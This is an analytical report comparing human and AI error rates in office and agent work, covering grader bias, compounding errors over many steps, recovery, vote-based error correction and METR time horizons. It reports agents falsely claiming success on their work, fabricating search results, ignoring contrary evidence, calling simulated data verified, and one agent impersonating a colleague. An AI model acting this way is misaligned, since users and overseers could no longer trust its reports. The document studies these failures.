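People who grade AI work might hold it to a stricter standard than a colleague's work, much as the Copenhagen radiology staff accepted fewer errors from AI than from people. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index could have this bias because they know that the reference is the human version. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among evaluators, but a shared bias could also lead them to agree. Agreement was also likely to be high because agents failed almost every project. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

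One reason to doubt that bias explains most of the failures is that human graders often prefer AI work. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of 1,320 professional tasks, experts compare the AI's output with a human professional's. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026 the experts preferred the work of GPT-5.2 Pro in 60% of comparisons and judged another 14% to be ties. They also note that little is known about how much these experts rely on superficial features, which could help a polished AI document as easily as harm it.

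The second reason comes from an automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built for the Remote Labor Index. Its developers tuned it to match the pass rate that human evaluators had given to earlier models. On newer models, it was far more generous than the human evaluators:

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The Center for AI Safety attributes this gap to flaws that the automated judge misses because it cannot operate professional software well. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice these flaws. A constant human bias would not explain the gap, because the tuning would have built most of that bias into the judge.

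A direct test would hide from evaluators which version is human and mix in work by a second freelancer. The share of that freelancer's projects that evaluators rejected would give a human rejection rate to compare with the agents'.

### Whether the tasks favour one side

These results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its comparisons on GDPval but reached an automation rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, though it ran at a higher effort setting on GDPval. Neither percentage describes office work in general. GDPval's tasks mostly involve research and writing and take professionals about seven hours on average, while the Remote Labor Index includes many multimedia projects and has an average of 29 hours.

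Some of the task selection works against AI. Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If the task had stayed, AI would have had at least one success. The Remote Labor Index leaves out back-end software development, where AI agents are strong, because evaluators cannot easily judge it on a web page. APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and law, used AI models to make its tasks harder.

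The selection of freelancers and projects also favours the humans in the Remote Labor Index. The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform where the researchers recruited them, and they supplied samples of their past work. The researchers then cut the initial 550 projects to 240, partly by filtering for quality. Projects that a freelancer had abandoned or done badly were therefore unlikely to be included.

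Other choices in the design of these tests help the AI agents. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that requires talking to a client, such as tutoring and customer service. The index and GDPval both supply complete instructions and the necessary files at the start, whereas an employee often has to find out what a manager wants. About 5% of GDPval's tasks require forecasts or plans for a period that has since passed, so an agent with web access may be able to look up what happened.

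These biases do not cancel out predictably, so a company should give more weight to results for its own type of work than to an overall score. An agent's score of 41.3% on freelance projects is weak evidence of how well it would reconcile invoices.

### Human and AI rates by type of work

The table pairs human and AI rates from the studies discussed so far. A dash means these studies contain no usable rate, although other research may have one. None of the studies gives paired error rates for transcription or programming.

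| Work and error counted | Unit | People | AI | Fair match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting trial data, any error | Task | 20% | 15% (people with AI help) | Yes, but only for AI as an aid |
| Extracting study data, any error | Data item | — | 8.0% and about 27% in separate studies | No: no human rate for the same items |
| Clinical notes, any hallucination | Note | 20% | 31% | Yes, in a vendor's study |
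| Citing sources, serious misstatement | Cited claim | 8.0% | — | No: legal AI tools have rates per answer |
| Listing references, invented work | Reference | 0.14% | 18% (GPT-4) | No: published papers against raw drafts |
| Typing from a form, wrong value | Field | 0.29% | — | No |
| Building a spreadsheet, wrong cell | Cell | 3.9% | — | No |
| Answering factual questions from memory, wrong answer | Question | — | 22% (Fable 5.1) | No |
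| Reporting on one's own work, false claim of success | Task | — | 2% to 65%, by model, without hazards | No |
| Freelance projects, not acceptable | Project | — | 58.7% (Fable 5.2) | No: the human work is the reference |

AI working alone did not make fewer errors than people in any of the matched comparisons. However, most of the AI error rates are for models that newer ones have surpassed, while the human rates are unlikely to have changed much. Error rates from 2025 may therefore still be accurate for people but too high for current AI.

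AI is probably about as accurate as people at extracting data from documents, where the measured error rates overlap and people with AI help do at least as well as people alone. It also appears to be about as accurate at appraising research papers, though this comparison rests on very few errors. In early 2026, experts preferred AI work more often than not for self-contained professional documents like those in GDPval. This suggests that AI work is of higher overall quality, but the experts did not count errors.

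AI still does worse than experienced professionals on most of the multimedia projects in the Remote Labor Index and on open-ended research and design at Epoch. People also did better in the only paired result for clinical notes, at least on hallucinations. Human error rates are well established for typing, spreadsheets and citations, which make up much of ordinary office work, but no one can say whether people or AI systems are more accurate at these tasks until AI systems do the same work under the same counting rules.

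## How errors build up over many steps

Companies usually delegate whole tasks rather than single steps. How often a task fails depends on how errors at its steps combine. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents, measures the length of a task by the number of decisions and actions needed to complete it. It lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict how reliably agents complete long tasks. The simplest candidate is a formula that treats every step alike.

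### When every step must be right

Suppose that a task has N necessary steps, that each is right with probability p whatever happened at the others, and that nobody corrects a mistake. The chance of completing the task is then:

success = p^N

At p = 0.99, the probability of success falls below one half at 69 steps, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Solving the formula for the number of steps gives ln(s) ÷ ln(p), the length of the longest task that a worker completes with a chosen probability s.

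| Error rate per step | Longest task with at least a 50% chance of success | Longest task with at least a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 steps | 2 steps |
| 1% | 68 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.3% | 230 steps | 35 steps |
| 0.1% | 692 steps | 105 steps |
| 0.01% | 6,931 steps | 1,053 steps |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this relationship to argue that small gains in accuracy matter more than they seem to. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% per step would barely show on a test of single steps, but it lets a worker complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. The table also shows that reliable success requires much shorter tasks. A worker with a 1% error rate has about a 50% chance of completing a task of 68 steps, but a 90% chance only on tasks of up to 10 steps.

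People regularly finish ordinary work of 1,000 steps, even though the formula makes it look almost impossible. HEART's error probability for following a procedure with some checking is 0.003. At that rate, a person would have a 5% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, and would make three errors on average.

They can do so because many errors do no harm and people notice and undo many of the others. If someone corrected 95% of their errors, 0.00015 errors per step would remain, and the chance of a result with no uncorrected errors after 1,000 steps would rise from 5% to 86%.

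The formula also treats the number of steps as fixed, but Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. So a long record of actions may be a result of errors as well as a cause of them.

### Recovery

Wang and colleagues set out a slightly larger model, in which a run is always in one of three states: clean, containing an error, or failed beyond repair. At each step:

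- a clean run acquires an error with probability q;
- a run that contains an error returns to clean with probability r, fails for good with probability b, and otherwise carries the error forward;
- a failed run stays failed.

With q = 0.03, r = 0.25 and b = 0.05, 97% of runs are clean after the first step and 3% contain an error. After the second step, 94.8% are clean, 5.0% contain an error and 0.15% have failed. The clean runs include the 0.75% of all runs that had an error and recovered from it. Repeating the calculation for 100 steps, with b fixed at 0.05, gives the following results.

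| Chance of an error per step (q) | Chance of recovery per step (r) | Clean | Containing an error | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 89% |
| 0.015 | 0 | 22% | 9% | 69% |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 23% | 8% | 69% |
| 0.03 | 0.25 | 58% | 6% | 36% |

The first row gives the same result as the simple formula, 0.97^100, or about 5%. Halving the error rate helps about as much as adding a 5% chance of recovery per step, and a 25% chance of recovery helps far more. Runs that still contain an error at the end matter to a user because they look finished, and in the first row they slightly outnumber the clean runs.

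The worker eventually recovers from a share r ÷ (r + b) of errors, which is 83% in the last row. Recovery therefore depends on both how quickly an error does damage and how quickly someone notices it. For the person with an error probability of 0.003, the same values of r and b raise the chance of a clean result after 1,000 steps from 5% to about 60%. If an error has only a 1% chance per step of doing irreversible damage, that chance rises to about 88%. Work in which mistakes stay harmless for a while, such as drafting a document, suits an error-prone worker better than work in which they take effect at once, such as sending payments.

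AI agents' measured rates of recovery from serious mistakes are low. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, work at a computer terminal and bioinformatics. Two annotators independently marked the first decision in each run that was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from any path to a solution. After such a mistake, the agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake. Slips that did not endanger the task were not counted, so the recovery rate for all errors is probably higher.

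Whether agents recovered from mistakes depended heavily on feedback. Agents working on software often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered because the environment exposed the problem. Agents working in a terminal noticed their errors but had less feedback and stayed stuck.

*GTAGym* (2026), a test of agents in video games, reports a similar result under a different definition of recovery. It counts an error as recovered only if the agent meets the recovery criterion within the next ten decisions, and agents did so in 179 of 565 cases (31.7%). In the three-state model with b at 0.05, a recovery chance of about 5% per step would produce roughly that rate. This corresponds to the third row of the table, in which 69% of 100-step runs fail.

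More recent AI models have not solved the problem. *SecondChance* (2026) tests whether agents can repair an error at 129 points in simulated tasks, and it distinguishes correcting the error from recovering completely. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of its runs unaided and in 27% with a repair plan. In one simulated environment, 40 of the 84 runs that went on to succeed left the original error in place, so a success rate can overstate how often the work is free of errors.

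An agent is more likely to recover if something signals the error. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses a three-state model with separate recovery rates for badly formed commands, which software rejects, and well-formed commands that do the wrong thing, which software carries out. In an experiment by Kraishan that Wang and colleagues cite, agents pointed out a tool's obvious error message in 91% of trials, but a believable wrong value in only 59%.

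Attempts at recovery can also do damage. Wang and colleagues describe a benchmark, UndoBench, in which an agent's action takes effect but the confirmation gets lost. Simply retrying the action duplicated its effect in 53% of trials. Similarly, an agent in AppWorld paid the same coworker twice.

Researchers can estimate the probabilities in such models from records of agents' runs, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) does so to calculate the chance that an agent reaches success before failure. The probability of irreversible failure is hard to estimate because, as *Failure as a Process* (2026) points out, an error may have been recoverable even if no agent in the data recovered from it.

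### Errors that lead to more errors

The simple formula assumes that one error does not change the chance of another. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task easy enough to rule out failures of planning or knowledge. They gave AI models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

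All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. If they had stayed at 99% accuracy on each step, their chance of making no errors would have remained above 50% for 68 steps. For the best of them, Qwen3-32B, that chance fell below 50% within 15 steps.

Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. The growing conversation might have confused the models, or their own earlier mistakes might have. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they added errors to the history. The largest models they tested this way coped well with a long history when it was correct, but were still less accurate when it was full of mistakes.

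This experiment is strong evidence of cause and effect because the researchers chose the errors themselves. However, Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this may be because the models were trained for success on tasks instead of for predicting the next word, or because they worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers.

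Reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks in one turn. GPT-5, a 2025 model, could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4, from the same year, could add up 432. If errors were independent, the models would make about one error in 10,000 steps and one in 1,900, both of which would be below the ordinary human range of one in 100 to one in 1,000 that Boring and Gertman give. This is a narrow task, however, and models can go wrong in many more ways on an office task with ambiguous instructions.

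Errors also tend to follow errors in more realistic work. In the software and terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. The first error may not have caused the second, because agents make more errors throughout a difficult task. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison that reduces this problem by examining repeated runs of the same AI model on the same task. When an agent departed from the usual sequence of actions, the chance that its next action would also depart from it rose by 22.7 percentage points.

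When one error leads to others, errors cluster, so more runs have no errors at the same average error rate, just as more reports do. The simple formula is therefore not necessarily too optimistic in these cases.

For a task that allows no errors, only the first one matters. A more general formula therefore uses the hazard rate, h, which is the chance of failing at a step after getting that far without failure:

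success = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_N)

If the hazard rate is constant, this reduces to the simple formula. If it rises during a task, long tasks fail more often than you would predict from short ones, and if it drops, less often. Researchers fit agents' success rates with half-life curves, which assume a constant hazard rate, and with Weibull curves, which allow it to rise or fall.

### Predictions for longer tasks

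*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open AI models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The average success rate was 76.3% on tasks that would take a person up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52.1% on longer tasks.

The paper concludes that success falls faster than the simple formula predicts for most of the models. It treats a medium task as two short tasks in a row and a long task as four. Mistral Nemo, for example, completed 53.5% of short tasks, so the formula predicts 0.535², or 28.6%, for medium ones, but the model completed 12.1%. For Qwen3 30B, the formula predicts 33.0% for long tasks, but the model completed 22.2%.

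The same calculation for all ten models on long tasks does not support the conclusion.

| AI model | Success on short tasks | Predicted success on long tasks | Observed success on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
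| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Eight of the ten did better than predicted, although several of the differences are within the margin of error. On medium tasks, six of the ten did worse than predicted, one by a fraction of a point.

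Using four as the exponent also favors their conclusion. A long task takes a person at least 30 minutes and a short one at most 5, so the long task takes at least six times as long. With an exponent of six, all ten models did better than predicted.

However, tasks that take people the same amount of time can take an agent very different numbers of steps. Khanal and colleagues found that a document-processing task of 45 to 60 minutes might take an agent only 4 to 8 actions, while a software task of the same length took 15 to 25. This helps explain why average success was slightly higher on very long tasks than on long ones. The simple formula would predict lower success if the longer tasks had more steps. On a score that gives credit for partly finished work, software engineering results fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, while document-processing results fell only from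 0.74 to 0.71.

Averaging over easy and hard tasks also makes success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent always succeeds at half of a company's tasks and has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of the others. Its average success rate is 75%. If every task becomes four times as long, applying the formula to that average predicts a success rate of 32%. But the agent still succeeds at all of the easy tasks and 6% of the hard ones, so its actual average is 53%. A company that knows only the average success rate therefore can't use the formula to predict results on longer tasks.

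Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, avoided relying on human time by using artificial tasks with a known number of steps. In one, the agent followed a hidden chain, inspecting each link to find the next. In others, it tracked account balances, followed the value of a variable or edited a string of text. Mittal reports that a formula of the form p^N described the results better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

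The projections in the same paper do not follow from that formula. Mittal gives a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and projects success of 42% on tasks of 8 steps and 24% on tasks of 100. But 0.61^8 is about 2%, and 0.61^100 is effectively zero. No single value fits both projections, because 42% after 8 steps would require a reliability of about 0.90 per step and 24% after 100 would require about 0.99.

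The paper does not give a formula for estimating reliability per step. One possible explanation is that Mittal projected each combination of model and task separately and then averaged the results. If 42% of the combinations were almost perfect and the rest had a per-step reliability of 0.33, the mean would be 0.61 and average success after 8 steps would be about 42%. Whatever the explanation, 0.61 is not a suitable per-step reliability for predicting how an agent will perform.

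The observed results are more informative. On the hidden chain, several models went from perfect to poor within a few steps.

| AI model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |

Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time at 8 steps. If its reliability per step had stayed the same, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time at 16 steps, but it managed only 13%. Both measured rates match multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs, though the gap between 76% and 13% is still too wide to be chance. Across all the long tasks, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third. Both results suggest that the hazard rate rises with the number of steps,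 at least for these models, which are now old.

Mittal also tested agents with a shortened history, and their success fell more steeply as tasks grew longer. Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, had found that a model was more accurate when it saw only its most recent turns. Differences between the tasks probably explain this. To keep a running total, a model needs only the latest total and the next number, so deleting old turns removes mistakes without removing anything useful. In a more complicated task, deleting the history can remove something the agent needs later.

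### How 95 failed runs went wrong

Success rates don't show when an error first occurred or whether anyone could have stopped it. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues published a detailed study of 95 failed runs from six systems in which several AI agents work together. Most of the runs were attempts to answer difficult research questions. For each run, they recorded the earliest error that led to the failure, whether anything in the record contradicted it, and how the agents responded.

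One illustrative case shows how a small error can waste the rest of a run. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues could measure the timing of the error in 88 runs. The error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before the failure became visible was another 67% of the run. Of all 95 errors, 42% were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as a search result that no search had returned.

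In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven of them. In 41, an agent had the evidence but never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and the agents responded in 34, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the faulty belief or data, though four removed part of it. When agents made a new plan, they typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

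This last finding is weaker than it sounds because the sample contains only failed runs. If an agent had fully repaired an error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out. For the same reason, the 72% cannot show whether evidence is less useful to agents than to people, or how often agents use it successfully. Rahman and colleagues included successful runs, so their recovery rates are better evidence on that point.

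Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs, with a separate copy reading each one. Wang and colleagues did not have people annotate the same runs by the same rules, so they could not measure agreement. They compared Claude's annotations with existing human labels of the decisive mistake. Claude's label was within one step of the human label in 59% of the 88 runs. Claude placed the error earlier than the human label in 37 runs and later in 11. Some of that difference is expected, because Claude looked for the earliest error and the human annotators looked for the one whose correction would have saved the run. For the same reason, the median of 18% would probably be higher under the human definition.

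Some failures were not an agent's fault. In one of the systems, a content filter sometimes crashed a run by blocking a request, and the surrounding software then usually printed a final answer that no agent had written. A text search of the larger collection, which did not depend on Claude's judgement, found such a crash in 26 of that system's 58 runs.

If errors usually enter early, they can spread through most of the run before a check at the end. Wang and colleagues judged that returning to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would have repeated it.

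### A million steps without an error

Catching each error at the step where it occurs prevents it from spreading. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this approach on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. AI models working alone had done well only up to five or six disks. The shortest solution for 20 disks has 1,048,575 moves.

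The MAKER system assigns several separate agents to each move of the puzzle. Each agent receives the current position, the previous move and a strategy, and returns the next move and the resulting position. It does not receive the earlier conversation, so mistakes there cannot affect its answer. The agents' answers count as votes, and the system accepts an answer once it leads every other by a set number of votes, k.

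If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the chance that the right answer wins is:

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

If an agent makes an error on one move in 1,000, a system that uses a single agent per move has essentially no chance of completing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million per move, which gives a 35% chance of a perfect solution. Requiring a lead of three reduces it to about one in a billion, which raises the chance to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason before it answers, and the system completed every move correctly.

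The required lead grows only slowly with the number of moves, so longer tasks remain practical. But splitting the work finely is essential, because if each agent had to make many moves before the vote, few would get the whole sequence right, and the system would need far more votes.

The calculation also depends on agents not making the same mistakes. In a trial of 10,000 sampled moves, two independent runs never both failed on the same move. In the full puzzle, however, agents repeatedly got some moves wrong, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced such errors by discarding any response that was too long or in the wrong format, because both were signs that the agent had become confused.

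Voting cannot correct an error that most agents share. If the most popular answer were wrong on one move in 100,000, the system would make about ten errors in a million moves, and extra votes would make those errors more certain. When each vote has a 40% chance of being right and all the wrong votes go to the same answer, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of a correct result to 23%.

Human double entry is a simpler version of the same method, but it works less well. In the data that Garza and colleagues pooled, the error rate was 0.29% when one person typed each form and 0.14% when two people did, though the two rates come from different studies. If two people each made errors independently at the 0.29% rate, both would get the same field wrong less than once in 100,000 fields. Shared causes, such as an illegible form, may explain much of the difference between that figure and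 0.14%.

MAKER therefore needs steps whose answers a program can compare. Each Towers of Hanoi move has one correct answer under the given strategy, so two agents that find it will write exactly the same thing. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could also test the agents on sample moves in advance to choose a large enough lead. They supplied the strategy as well, so the result shows that AI models can carry out a long plan without error but doesn't show whether they can devise one.

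Some office work meets these conditions. Reading the ten fields of an invoice is a series of small steps, each with one correct value, and a program can compare three readings before anything enters the payment system. Deciding whether to dispute the invoice is harder to check, because two sensible replies to the supplier would not match word for word. Another agent or a person would have to judge whether the replies agree, and that judgement has an error rate too.

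## Agent success rates by length of task

Predicting an agent's success on a task from its error rate per step requires knowing the number of steps, but most office work has no agreed way to count them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

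### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has complete instructions and a program that scores the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the measurement has four stages:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task as quickly as they can.
2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Two successful attempts of one hour and four hours, for example, give a length of two hours.
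3. The agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form:

success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, an agent succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

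The human times are less reliable than the formula suggests. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They report that about four people typically attempted each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

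A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who were new to the task, so METR compares them to those of a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the project would need less time. METR also counts only coherent tasks that nobody could easily split up, so 1,000 separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, and a week's pile of invoices counts as many short tasks.

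A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For many of its failures, running it again would therefore not have helped.

### Horizons in 2026

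Time horizons have grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. In January, METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days, or a little over six months. It published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, which is equivalent to a tenfold increase per year. According to the same report, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week.

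Estimates of individual horizons are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few long tasks at the time, and it was more likely to have guessed how long those take humans. By May, METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but a horizon of a work week is still best read as a rough figure.

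METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. In the curve above, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1, and less when β is below 1. For nine of the ten most capable models in METR's early 2026 data, the estimated β was below 1. If GPT-6 Astra's curve is similar, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of less than 10 hours.

The 80% figures depend heavily on the choice of curve. METR (2026) reported in March that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% horizons are off by a factor of about ten. The difference arises because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so an agent's success on a typical two-hour task differs from its average success over all two-hour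 tasks. Moss also fitted four growth trends that match past data equally well but give very different forecasts.

Agents did worse in the November update when the work needed judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers train models by rewarding correct results, which is easiest when a program can check them, as in coding and mathematics. METR had already found that agents' performance drops substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

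Human time is also a poorer guide to difficulty outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time barely predicted success on video-understanding tasks, and a similar result from Mertens and colleagues for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In the Remote Labor Index, too, agents were no less successful on projects that had taken freelancers longer. An agent with a 40-hour horizon on software tasks may therefore fail at a 20-minute design job.

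Even within software, equal proportional increases in the horizon are not always equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI and compared this with how long it takes humans. Difficulty rose steadily with length over most of the range but barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates predicted results on tasks excluded from the fitting better than METR's type of curve did. But the two curves almost coincide for the strongest models, so this correction hardly changes the latest 50% horizons.

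### The half-life hypothesis

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a dispute about how to interpret the curve. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate for each minute a task would take a human. The agent would then have a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. This is the formula for independent steps, with minutes in place of steps.

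In January 2026, an analysis by Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to the data. These include a shape parameter κ:

success = 0.5^((t ÷ h)^κ)

A shape of 1 gives a constant hazard rate, a shape below 1 gives one that falls as tasks get longer, and a shape above 1 gives one that rises. Hamilton found a shape of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models. The table shows what these shapes imply for workers with the same 50% horizon.

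| Length of task | Shape 1 (constant hazard) | Shape 0.6 | Shape 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the horizon | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A worker with a lower shape does worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a half-life would predict. Ord accepted the result and concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". One possible reason is that an agent that has understood a problem after the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

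Averaging over easy and hard tasks makes success fall more slowly with length, even when the hazard rate within every task is constant. A slower fall in the average therefore does not show that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proved how far it extends. If the overall curve is Weibull with a shape of 0.6, the hazard rate within each task could have any shape of 0.6 or more. It could be falling, constant or rising, and a suitable mix of easy and hard tasks would produce exactly the same curve, so more data of the same kind would not show which is true. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard rate but varied in difficulty, the fitted shape was 0.53, lower than Hamilton found for leading models.

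### Evidence from repeated runs

METR's agents attempt each task several times, and the results suggest that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If they were equally difficult, an agent's repeated runs on a task would often have different results. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that all of an agent's runs on a task would have the same result about 60% of the time if the runs were independent, but the actual figure was 83%.

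Zhao's method uses the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed. Two runs have twice the total hazard of one. If the hazard rate is constant, a single run of a task twice as long has the same total, so its chance of success should equal the chance that both shorter runs succeed. If the hazard rate rises during a task, a single run reaches that total on a task less than twice as long.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 1.4-hour tasks and 40% of two-hour tasks. If two runs both succeed at 40% of the one-hour tasks, matching one run's success rate on two-hour tasks, the hazard rate within tasks is constant. If both succeed at 50% of them, matching one run's success rate on 1.4-hour tasks, the hazard rate is rising. In general, with a within-task shape of k, two runs both succeed at length t as often as one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t.

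Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data. Across more than 600 combinations of model and method, no 95% interval lay entirely in the range for a falling hazard rate. This removes the main evidence for a falling rate but does not rule one out.

The evidence for a rising rate is weaker. In the newer release, nine of the ten most capable models had intervals entirely within the range for a rising rate when Zhao used all the tasks, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. This may be partly because fewer tasks give wider intervals, but the typical estimate also moved closer to a constant rate.

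### The same task at two lengths

The method also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as difficult as a one-hour task. A longer task might instead be harder from the start, for example because it comes with more files to read. METR's data cannot be used to test this assumption, because the records of whether a run succeeded look the same in both cases.

To test the assumption, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open AI model, 100 chains of simple arithmetic. Each step multiplied the previous result by a number from one list and added a number from another, and all results were between 0 and 9. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model attempted each version eight times.

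The same steps were harder when they belonged to a longer task. In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) of the short version of the task, but only 573 of 800 runs (72%) of the long one. Repeating the experiment with new chains gave gaps of 9.5 to 14 percentage points. With another model, gpt-oss-20b, and chains of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 31.5 points.

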